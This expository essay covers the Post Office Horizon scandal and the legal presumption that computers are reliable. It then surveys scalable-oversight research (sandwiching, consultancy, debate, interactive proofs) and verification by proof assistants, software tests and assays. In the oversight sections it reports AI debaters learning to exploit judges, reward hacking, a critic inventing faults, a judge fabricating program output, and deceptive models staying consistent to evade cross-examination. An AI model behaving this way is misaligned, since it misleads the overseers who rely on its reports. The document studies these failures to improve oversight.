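### How the presumption moved the burden of proof

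Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required some proof that a computer was working before English courts could use its evidence in criminal cases. Parliament repealed it in 1999, just as Horizon was coming into use. As Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* explains, the repeal left a common-law presumption that computer evidence is reliable unless someone shows otherwise.

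The presumption did not formally change the prosecution's duty in a criminal trial to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. But the prosecution first had to prove that money was missing, and the presumption let it do so by producing Horizon's figures. The court would assume that the figures were correct, and the sub-postmaster, who was responsible for the branch, would have to explain the loss. To dispute the figures, the sub-postmaster needed evidence that Horizon had malfunctioned. Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that such evidence is unlikely to be available to anyone without access to the system.

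The Post Office was also far richer than the sub-postmasters who sued it in the High Court. It spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop them from proving that Horizon was to blame, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

The legal presumption that computers are reliable may not have been the main cause of the sub-postmasters' convictions. In Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist reports knowing of no case against a sub-postmaster in which anyone quoted it. The presumption may still have had an influence, since lawyers rarely cite a rule that everyone takes for granted. But the Post Office also failed to investigate Horizon's faults properly and to disclose them to defendants, so a different rule of evidence would have helped only if it had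 forced the Post Office to reveal what it knew.

Restoring section 69 might not have done that. In a comment on the same page, an academic who has worked as an expert witness recalls that the old law had many exceptions and that people argued about who was qualified to certify a computer. In one well-known case, a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. Like the hospital administrator, the detective could satisfy a legal requirement without being able to tell whether the machine was right.

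### Redress and reform

An Act of Parliament quashed the Horizon convictions on 24 May 2024, after more than 100 sub-postmasters had won individual appeals. By the second half of 2025, more than 9,000 claimants had received over £1.2 billion in compensation, according to the BBC's *All Post Office Horizon victims entitled to free legal advice*.

People convicted because of Capture, the Post Office software that preceded Horizon, have had less success. In early 2026, Flinders reported in *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* that campaigners had identified 29 prosecutions and that no conviction had yet been overturned. Forensic investigators had found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture caused shortfalls. The government wanted these people to appeal individually, although few can have kept documents from more than 25 years ago.

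Reform of the presumption has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in 2025, and in March 2026 the House of Lords debated Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to abolish the presumption. Under her amendment, computer evidence would still have been admissible if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot, a long-standing campaigner for the sub-postmasters, as saying that the minister seemed determined to deal with the issue through the rules of criminal procedure instead. Baroness Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, and the bill became law in May 2026.

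The main objection to reform is that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, so prosecutors could face long delays if they had to prove that each device worked. In Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, Baroness Kidron replies that the spread of computer evidence is a reason to test it more carefully. The objection is also weaker against the amendment than against section 69, because the amendment would have allowed evidence that nobody challenged, and most defendants have no reason to dispute the time on a text message. Other countries seem to manage with stricter rules. According to a letter from the minister that Arbuthnot described, German systems must meet formal test protocols before courts can rely on their output, and French law requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered.

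Judges and jurors would not need to read computer code to apply a stricter rule. An earlier amendment, which Arbuthnot and others proposed in 2024, listed matters a court could consider, such as how the owner monitored the system, what it did about errors and whether an independent body had audited it. A judge with no technical training could have asked the Post Office for a list of Horizon's known faults. But the judge would have depended on what the Post Office disclosed, and the expert witness who remembered the store detective warns that organisations can delay disclosure or plead confidentiality and cost. Defendants who rely on legal aid may also struggle to find an expert who can work out what to ask for.

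Probable Futures, a research project at Northumbria University, argues that the presumption is outdated for AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities, such as software that identifies suspects from their faces. Such a system can work as designed and still name the wrong person, so proof that the computer was operating properly would not show that its answer was right.

A proposed US rule, draft Rule 707 in a report from US Courts (2025), addresses this more directly. It covers machine output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. If a party offered such output without an expert witness, the output would have to meet the same standard of reliability as an expert's evidence. The committee's explanatory note gives the example of a witness who ran the program but knows little or nothing about its reliability. The rule would not apply to simple scientific instruments.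 Unlike in the Horizon cases, where the sub-postmasters had to show that the system was unsound, the party using the machine's answer would have to show that the method behind it was sound.

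## Debate and other methods that help a weaker judge

In court, a lawyer can cross-examine the other side's expert, so jurors hear objections they could not have raised themselves. AI researchers have borrowed this idea for scalable oversight, the study of how a weaker judge can reliably evaluate a more capable AI system. The judge may be a person or a less capable AI model.

The research also matters for training, because a judge who gives wrong answers a good rating teaches the model to produce more of them.

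### Placing a model between non-experts and experts

To test an oversight method, researchers need questions that the judge can't answer but someone else can. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a design, now known as sandwiching, that places a model between two groups of people. Non-experts try to get correct answers from the model without expert help, and experts supply the answers used to score them.

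Samuel Bowman and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind in 2022. Participants discussed multiple-choice questions with a language model. Some questions tested factual knowledge and others tested comprehension of a long text. The participants did better than either unassisted people or the model alone.

People can get this result without evaluating anything the model tells them. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of questions, and the model gets 70% right whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the questions they know and copies the model on the rest, they score 30% + (70% × 70%) = 79%. This gain disappears once the model knows everything the person knows.

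Recchia and colleagues reanalysed Bowman's data and found signs of this strategy. On the factual questions, participants who ended with the right answer had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, compared with 5.6 for those who ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had been exposing the model's errors, one might expect the opposite. But people probably ask more about harder questions, so the pattern doesn't show that asking did harm. On the reading questions, the number of messages made no clear difference.

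### Consultancy and debate

In consultancy, one model argues for one answer, and the judge can usually question it. Researchers normally choose which answer the model defends and pick the wrong one half the time, so a judge who always accepts the model's answer will be right 50% of the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use chatbots.

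Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides which one is right. The method depends on lies being easier to refute than to tell convincingly. A false argument must go wrong at some step, and if the opponent points it out, the judge needs to check only that step. Goldman's novice had much the same opportunity when listening to two experts disagree.

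Debate can fail if the false step in an argument is too technical for the judge, or if the argument is so tangled that even an honest opponent can't find the mistake.

### A debate about a short program

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reproduces a debate about a programming exercise. The program had to calculate how many points on a grid someone must block for a given whole number n. One model, the proposer, submitted a program that starts with m = 1, doubles m while it is smaller than n, then prints 4 × m. Another model, the critic, objected that the program fails when n = 0, where only the central point needs blocking and the right answer is 1.

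A judge who has never programmed can check most of this objection. When n is 0, m starts at 1, which is not smaller than 0, so the program doubles nothing and prints 4. The critic wrongly said that it would print 0, but the mistake is harmless because 0 and 4 are both wrong. The judge would still have to read the exercise to confirm that the right answer is 1.

A single failure like this proves that the program is wrong, even if the judge does not know what a good program would look like. Proving that a program is right is much harder, because a judge who tried three other values and found no fault would still not know whether the program worked for the rest.

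The actual judge was a small AI model, and its verdict was wrong. It wrote a table in which the program prints 1 when n is 0, and it attributed this output to a special instruction that the program doesn't contain. It then rejected the critic's objection with 99% confidence. The debate had raised a decisive point that took a few seconds to check, but the judge didn't check it properly.

### Cross-examining a model

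Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can do better than simply copying a model's answers. In their first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They could question GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, but could not use the web. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right for exactly three of each person's four, but told participants only that it was right most of the time.

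Participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% of the time afterwards (95% confidence interval 68% to 74%). They would have scored 75% by copying the model's answers. They fell short of this even though the instructions had taught them ways to cross-examine the model, such as clearing the conversation and asking again to see whether it contradicted itself.

Participants ended with the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model's own answer had been wrong. In 20 of the 72, the model's replies happened to support the right answer. In another 40, participants caught contradictions in its replies or worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, so questioning exposed about a fifth of the model's errors.

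The overall score implies that participants also rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. Under the earlier condition for useful review, people with these error rates would improve on a model only if it was right less than about 68% of the time.

Half of the participants had first read arguments that the model wrote for both answers, much like a debate with one round. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the improvement in accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. When the model's own answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were right significantly more often, and they did not seem to make more mistakes when the model was right. Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so the result needs repeating.

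Seeing both arguments made people move less strongly towards the model's answer, but it also made the probabilities they gave for their final answers less accurate on average.

Looking for contradictions works only if the model is inconsistent. A better model may give the same wrong answer every time, and a model that is deliberately misleading people could keep its answers consistent.

### When research strengthens a wrong belief

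In the second experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the web. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each, in similar fields, over several weeks. For each question, the freelancers read an answer from GPT-4, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer.

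The people with the list were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so neither group did better than GPT-4. The list may have failed partly because it was poor, as experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions were likely to help a non-expert.

On average, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing the research, even when the answer was wrong. Later in the study, the researchers offered $15 for every correct answer, but this did not prevent the effect. They attribute the effect to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes.

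One of the Lojban questions suggests how this could happen. It asked which of two sentences meant "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." Both options began with the same Lojban words, which GPT-4 translated as "At the funeral, I". Someone who looked up those words and found the translation was right might trust the answer more, even though the options differed only in the verb and the shared words couldn't help anyone choose between them.

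Another ten people answered the questions using the web but no AI, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but good researchers may do better if they don't see the machine's answer first.

### People who judge a debate

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested longer debates. They collected 507 human judgments in five experiments on ten scientific and technical topics that few people know well, such as mirror-image molecules and quantum computers. Participants chose between two statements, read what the models wrote, and chose again. The models were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The main comparison is between a group that read a debate and a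 group that talked to a consultant.

| Method | Judges | Right before | Right afterwards | Average confidence before | Average confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |

The debates clearly conveyed some useful information. Of the 54 people who started with the wrong statement, 19 (35%) switched to the right one. Only four of the 38 who started with the right statement (11%) switched to the wrong one. These shares would have been similar if people had been changing their minds at random.

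In the consultancy group, 16 of the 39 people who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one, and 18 of the 41 who started with the right answer switched to the wrong one. The consultant defended the wrong statement half the time, and people could not tell when. They still became much more confident, which is a bad result for a method of oversight.

Accuracy rose to 57.6% after the debate, which is too low for reliable oversight. Of the 92 judges, 39 were still wrong about a question with two possible answers. With so few judges, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so their final accuracy is not clearly better than chance.

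Carro and colleagues had some success combining the judgments of groups of three people who had read the same debate, giving more weight to the more confident members' votes. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Letting people discuss the debate brought no further improvement. Judges who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time, but they accounted for only 28% of the judgments. An organisation might use such a threshold to decide which cases to send to an expert.

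One of the debates shows how much a non-expert can judge by reading carefully. The question was whether the United States had restricted an existing market for supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or had only funded research and then lost interest. The model arguing that there had been a restriction, the answer the researchers had marked as true, named Concorde and said it entered commercial service in 1976. Its opponent replied in general terms that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist.

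A reader who knows nothing about aviation can see that the first argument is more specific. But the same model dated the US ban to 1973, three years before the service it supposedly restricted began. A careful judge could find this flaw in the argument for the "right" answer. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that no experts in these fields had verified their statements.

AI judges had mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. These results matter because developers would like to use AI judges when they need far more judgments than people can supply.

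### Debate as a source of training rewards

Elasky and colleagues examined whether debate could help AI judges decide which answers to reward in training. They used programming problems and visual puzzles so they could compare each verdict with the known result. In their version of debate, a proposer argues for its own answer and a critic may agree or disagree. They compared this with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for the same answer without a critic. In each of the five pairings they tried, a stronger model did the arguing and a weaker one judged.

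| Arguing model and judge | Wrong verdicts after consultancy | Wrong verdicts after debate | Correct verdicts in debate that the judge had checked for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 19.2% | 8.3% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 30.3% | 19.3% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 19.5% | 12.1% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 18.1% | 16.9% | 31% |
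| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 23.6% | 22.4% | 53% |

On their main measure, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, debate significantly improved results in the top three pairings but not in the other two. Most of the improvement came from the judge rejecting more wrong answers. With the larger Qwen models, for example, the judge accepted a wrong answer in 16.0% of cases after consultancy and 8.7% after debate.

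Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The debate about the grid came from the gpt-oss pairing, which met neither condition. That judge checked 82% of its correct verdicts in consultancy, but only 31% when there was a critic.

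The critic's opening statement accounted for almost all the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. One independent critique may therefore be enough, and it takes less work than a full debate. But critics can invent faults. In one case, a critic worked through a correct program, left out a step, and reported a wrong result. It repeated the error after the proposer had pointed it out.

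Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule. The figures on checking also come from an AI model that read the transcripts, and no person verified its readings. Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on the verdicts. Carro and colleagues mention two other projects from 2026 that did use debate in training. In one, debate reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task well). In the other, accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

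### Why the results differ

Some of the best results for debate come from experiments with hidden information. In studies by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), debaters could read a story that the judge could not see, and could quote passages that supported their answers. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy. When judges have all the information themselves, the benefit is usually smaller or absent. Debate seems better at supplying missing facts than at helping people reason about facts they already have.

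People gained from Carro and colleagues' debates, but most AI judges did not. Carro and colleagues suggest this is partly because the AI judges had probably learned the relevant facts in training, so they had less to gain. Like the human judges, most people who use AI in an unfamiliar field are missing facts. But a debater's claim about a drug is harder to trust than a quotation from a story, unless the judge has a reliable source to check it against.

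Judges' prior beliefs also affect what they take from a debate. Carro and colleagues first asked people for a general opinion, such as whether anyone had ever built a working supersonic aircraft. Among those with a false opinion, the debate raised accuracy on the specific question from 20% to 44%, so most of their answers were still wrong. In Recchia's second experiment, people saw the model's answer before doing their research, which gave them a belief to confirm. The same could happen to anyone who can guess which answer the machine favours.

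The effect of the gap in ability between judge and debaters is harder to assess. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that debate could reduce accuracy when the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model, which suggests that debate works best with a moderate gap. But the human judges in Carro's experiment were probably the furthest behind the debaters, and debate still helped them. Elasky's two conditions may predict when debate helps better than the overall gap does, since a weak judge can still check a simple objection.

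How effective debate looks depends on what it is compared with. It is easy to do better than a consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time, but much harder to do better than a model that usually picks the right one. Gemini 3 Flash, which Carro and colleagues used as one of their weaker judges, chose the right statement 92.9% of the time before seeing any debate. Copying its answers would have made people far more accurate than the 57.6% they achieved after a debate. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges do better than open consultancy with a leading model.

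A defender of debate can reply that it is meant for cases where nobody knows whether to trust the model. If a model might be trying to deceive its users, its accuracy on ordinary questions is a poor guide, and it makes more sense to compare debate with a consultant who is often wrong. That is a fair reason to continue the research, but not to use debate today on questions where tests have already shown that the model is very reliable.

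### A conversation as an interactive proof

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) proposes a method that needs only one model. The method draws on interactive proofs from computer science, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks. Each check must have a known chance of exposing a false claim, however the model answers.

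Their main example is an organiser who has to decide whether a conference schedule is free of conflicts. The organiser lists all the requirements, such as that no speaker is in two sessions at once, and picks one at random. The model has to point to the relevant entries, which the organiser compares with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the schedule.

A passed check may be very weak evidence. Suppose the schedule violates one of 20 requirements. A random check will miss the problem 95% of the time, and it takes 59 random checks to bring the chance of missing it below 5%. The organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. The method is useful only if each check has a good chance of exposing a false claim.

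Multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers, allows much stronger checks. Suppose a model claims that the product of matrices A and B is C. The person can pick a random column r of zeros and ones and check whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less arithmetic than repeating the whole multiplication. If C is wrong, the two results will differ for at least half of all possible columns, so a wrong product will pass five such checks at most (1/2)⁵, or about 3%, of the time.

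Zhang and colleagues then allow for mistakes by the person and the model. Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly. Let c be the probability that the person does carry it out correctly, and a the probability that an honest model gives an adequate answer. In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. The probability that it passes all n checks is then at most

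[1 − c(1 − q)]ⁿ

A true claim passes all n checks with a probability of at least

(ac)ⁿ

Both figures fall as n rises, so more checks reduce the risk of accepting a false claim but increase the risk of rejecting a true one. A review has to keep both error rates acceptably low.

In their numerical example, Zhang and colleagues want to accept at most 5% of false claims and reject at most 10% of true ones. They compare one person multiplying the matrices directly with the same person spending equal effort on five random checks. They assume the person gets the full multiplication right 93.8% of the time. For the short checks, a is 99%, q is 50%, and c works out at about 99.1%.

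| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Five random checks | 3.3% | 91.1% |

The full multiplication would expose any error if the person did it perfectly, but it misses the 5% target because people make mistakes in long calculations. The five short checks meet both targets.

This advantage depends on how difficult the full multiplication is. If it were half as demanding on Zhang and colleagues' scale, it would also meet both targets. They did not measure how reliably people carry out either method, and their simulations used a second AI model in place of the person. They also cite an earlier experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. Judgments of the steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable, so dividing a problem into small pieces does not guarantee that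 people will judge the pieces well. For some tasks, software such as a proof assistant can do the checking instead.

Most questions people ask AI models have no test like the one for matrices. Nobody knows how likely a random question is to expose a wrong diagnosis, so a patient can't calculate how many good replies would justify accepting a diagnosis.

### What the judge has to contribute

A judge needs less than full domain expertise to use these methods. The person using an interactive proof still has to know which checks count as evidence and carry them out accurately, and the judge of a debate has to recognise which claim would settle the matter, check it, and be willing to change their mind.

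Debate also assumes that at least one debater can find the flaw in a wrong answer. Two copies of the same model may share a false belief, and then neither will raise the objection the judge needs. In most of these experiments, the judge knew that one of the two answers was right. In practice both answers may be wrong, so refuting one doesn't show that the other is right.

Suppose two models disagree about a scan, and the judge is a hospital administrator with no medical training. If they disagree about whether the patient has had a particular operation, the administrator can look it up in the patient's records, but deciding whether a shadow is a tumour or a blood vessel still requires a radiologist.

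## Checks that do not depend on the reader's expertise

Some outputs are easy for almost anyone to check. Suppose a machine has to write 8,051 as the product of two smaller whole numbers, and it answers 83 × 97. Anyone who remembers long multiplication can confirm this in a minute. Finding the factors by hand takes longer, because a person dividing by each prime in turn, starting with 2, would reach 83 on the 23rd attempt. With numbers hundreds of digits long, a computer can still multiply quickly, but nobody has published a practical way for ordinary computers to recover the factors. Xataka's *La IA ha encontrado nuevas pistas para uno de los grandes problemas* explains that RSA, an encryption method that protects online payments, depends on this difference.

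The machine may have found 83 and 97 with a clever method or by guessing. The person checking doesn't need to know which, because multiplying them would expose a wrong answer. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) recommends pairing an untrusted finder with a trusted checker in this way for AI-produced research. If the finder makes a mistake, the check may fail, but a false statement can't pass.

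Suppose the machine answers that 8,053 has no factors except 1 and itself. This is true, but no single multiplication can confirm it. A person would have to divide 8,053 by all 24 primes up to 89, or learn enough number theory to use a shorter test. It is often easier to check that something exists than to check that it doesn't. Many mathematical theorems are claims that something doesn't exist, so people need a proof to believe them.

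### How a proof assistant works

A written proof gives a non-expert little evidence of whether it is correct. The mathematician Terence Tao told Live Science, for its article *'Proof by intimidation'*, that bad mathematicians used to give themselves away by writing badly, but that AI has "broken that signal".

A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a formally written proof. Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean in 2013 while working at Microsoft, where he used such tools to show that software had no bugs. Lean is the one that AI companies have used for their recent results.

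One of Eigner and colleagues' test cases is the claim that 6 divides n³ − n for every whole number n from 0 upwards. It holds for n = 0, since 6 divides 0. When n rises by one, n³ − n grows by 3n(n + 1). Either n or n + 1 is even, so this increase is a multiple of 6. The claim therefore holds for 0 and carries over from each number to the next, so it holds for all of them.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a Lean proof must include every step, however trivial. Most readers would accept without comment that one of two consecutive numbers is even, but Lean requires a proof or a reference to a theorem it has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic, starting from a few axioms. The kernel doesn't assess how plausible an argument sounds, so persuasive writing has no effect on the result.

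The kernel could contain a bug. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and two versions are unlikely to share a bug. Eigner and colleagues are more cautious, because independently written programs are known to fail in correlated ways. Even so, the kernel is short enough for specialists to inspect closely, which nobody could do with an AI model.

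A formal proof in Lean can also contain a gap. Its writer can mark an unproved step with the word "sorry", or add an axiom that assumes what they were supposed to prove. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and an operator who can't follow the proof can still compare that list with Lean's three standard axioms.

### The proofs of VP ≠ VNP

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a conjecture that the computer scientist Leslie Valiant made in 1979. The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with top row a, b and bottom row c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The formulas for larger tables follow the same pattern but have many more terms. For a table with 13 rows and 13 columns, each formula has more than six billion terms, according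 to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

Mathematicians have long known shortcuts for computing the determinant without writing out all its terms. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it requires grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. VP is roughly the class of expressions that people can compute efficiently with these operations. The permanent is in the broader class VNP but not in VP, so the two classes are different. On the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Lance Fortnow called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year".

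kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи* reports that Anthropic's paper is about 70 pages long and the Lean version about 73,000 lines. Anthropic said when it released the proof that no human mathematician had checked it. But Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* reports that three independently written checkers had accepted it. Someone with no training in complexity theory would get almost no grounds for believing the formal theorem from reading the paper, but could download the files, run a checker and have excellent grounds for believing it.

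People still have to check that the formal theorem is the one they meant, a point Anthropic's documentation also makes, according to NDTV. Someone must read the final statement and the definitions behind it, such as what counts as a circuit (a sequence of additions and multiplications) and how to measure its size. If the definition accidentally allowed circuits to add but not to multiply, the theorem would be true and the checkers would accept its proof, but Valiant's conjecture would still be open.

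Noticing such a mistake takes some knowledge of both Lean and complexity theory, but it is much less work than following the whole proof. Once a few specialists have done it, everyone else can rely on their reading. The saving is larger for the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The hypothesis fits in a few lines, while the proof that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on 20 November 2026 runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, more than any person could read.

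### Claim, artefact and verdict

Eigner and colleagues describe every such check in terms of a claim, an artefact and a verdict. The claim is what the author asserts in words. The artefact is what the tool runs, such as a formal theorem or a statistical script. The verdict is what the tool reports, such as "proof accepted". A good tool makes the verdict reliable for the artefact, but it can't guarantee that the artefact matches the claim. If an AI model wrote the artefact, it may have changed the claim when translating it.

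*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives a simple example. Someone asks for a proof that there are infinitely many odd numbers, and the AI writes a formal statement about prime numbers instead. Lean correctly accepts the proof, because there are also infinitely many primes, but the user asked for a proof of a different statement.

The error in another of their examples is harder to spot. A text defines n as the smallest natural number for which x + y = n has no solution in natural numbers. There is no such number, because x = n and y = 0 is always a solution. But one of Lean's standard functions returns 0 as the smallest member of an empty set. An AI that uses this function gives n the value 0, defines r as 1/(n + 1), which is 1, and proves that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. Lean accepts this proof as well, although r does not exist in the original text because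 n does not.

Sometimes the claim is unclear. Eigner and colleagues had an AI agent check the statement that the maximum of xe⁻ˣ for x ≥ 0 is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, or about 0.3679. The agent tested two readings in Lean, disproving that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proving that it rounds to 0.37. Only the person who wrote the statement can say which reading they meant.

A formal proof may also use a different argument from the written proof it was translated from. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². Anyone can see that this is wrong by setting x to 0, since the original expression is then 1 and the factorisation is −1. When they asked ChatGPT to translate the proof into Lean, it used the correct factors, and Lean accepted the result. A student might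 have concluded that Lean had approved the faulty proof.

Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof, announced in September 2026, that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. One inequality in the written paper relies on four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version needs five and is therefore weaker. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't establish every step in the paper.

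The general public knew the claim through the announcement. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* reports that what OpenAI later published was narrower than what had been announced. Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* adds that mathematicians were debating whether the theorem answers the original question, although nobody could fault its logic.

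Using more AI to compare claims with artefacts has had mixed success. In 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with other AI models doing most of the accuracy checks. Lean experts soon found serious errors. One looked at a book for which Meta reported translating 56% of the target statements and could not find a single accurate translation.

By Goldman's formula, agreement between AI systems is some evidence that a translation is faithful, unless the systems share all their mistakes. Eigner and colleagues therefore seem to go too far when they argue that agreement is never evidence, on the grounds that the systems may all misread the claim in the same way. But the Meta project shows how weak that evidence may be.

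Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always tell whether a mathematical text has a faithful translation. Their proof relies on definitions for which no general method can determine whether they make sense. People can still compare an ordinary theorem with its Lean version, as the experts who examined Meta's textbooks did.

### Software tests

Most software has no formal proof, so programmers run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with what they expect. Suppose a shop manager who can't program asks an AI model for software that takes 10% off orders over £100. The model also writes two tests, in which a £50 order should cost £50 and a £200 order should cost £180. The software passes both. The manager now knows how it handles those two orders, but not whether an order of exactly £100 gets the discount, or what happens when a customer returns half of a £150 order.

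She can write those tests herself, because she needs to know only the shop's rules, not how the code works. This is the main advantage of tests for non-experts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that the advantage is smaller if the AI also writes the tests, because they are then no longer independent evidence. A model that misreads "over £100" as "£100 or more" may put the same mistake into both the software and the test.

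Larger sets of tests have both accepted wrong solutions and rejected correct ones. Eigner and colleagues cite a 2023 study that made the tests in a standard benchmark more thorough, and a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct then failed. Developers used another benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, to compare AI models on real programming tasks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

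A test can reject correct software if, for example, it requires an error message with particular wording that the task never mentioned. The verdict "failed" is then accurate about the missing wording but wrong about whether the software does its job. A manager who sees only a red mark can't tell whether the fault is in the software or the test. Wang and colleagues report that less experienced developers say they gain the most from AI coding tools and also struggle the most to review the results. The researchers suggest giving these users evidence they can interpret, such as a visual preview of a web page.

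### Laboratory assays

In biology, an experiment can test a model's design. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes proteins that the company's general-purpose models helped design to bind to particular targets. A binding assay measures whether a protein sticks to its target, and the result doesn't depend on anyone understanding why the model produced a particular design.

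About 11% of the designs bound their targets, according to a UA.News report from the same month. Specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the figure describes the whole process, not GPT-6.2 alone.

A machine whose designs work only 11% of the time can be very useful if a laboratory can test them with an assay. Without a way to check them, that success rate would be too low to rely on. If each design has an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tests 26 of them has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The laboratory spends money and time on the designs that fail, but nobody has to rely on them.

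A positive result is evidence that the protein binds under the conditions of the assay. It does not show whether the protein also sticks to other molecules, works in a living cell or is safe. Someone who concludes from the result that the AI has found a drug is making a much larger claim than the assay supports. Testing that claim requires animal studies and clinical trials, which cost far more than the assay and may take years.

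### The cost of checking

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the cost of producing output is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. In the paper's model, automating a task gets cheaper as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow. Verification costs fall more slowly because they depend on human time and experience.

| | Affordable to verify | Unaffordable to verify |
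|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

Suppose an analyst takes ten hours to write a report and a colleague of equal skill takes two hours to check it. In 40 hours of combined work, they can produce about three checked reports. If AI reduces the writing time to almost nothing, they can spend all 40 hours checking and produce 20. Making the writing even faster adds no more checked reports. If the company has AI write 200 reports, it can either leave 180 of them unchecked or throw them away.

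Catalini and colleagues expect companies to use unchecked AI systems, because the company keeps the profit while other people bear much of the risk. They also think fewer people will be able to check these systems, because AI is replacing the junior jobs where people used to gain that expertise.

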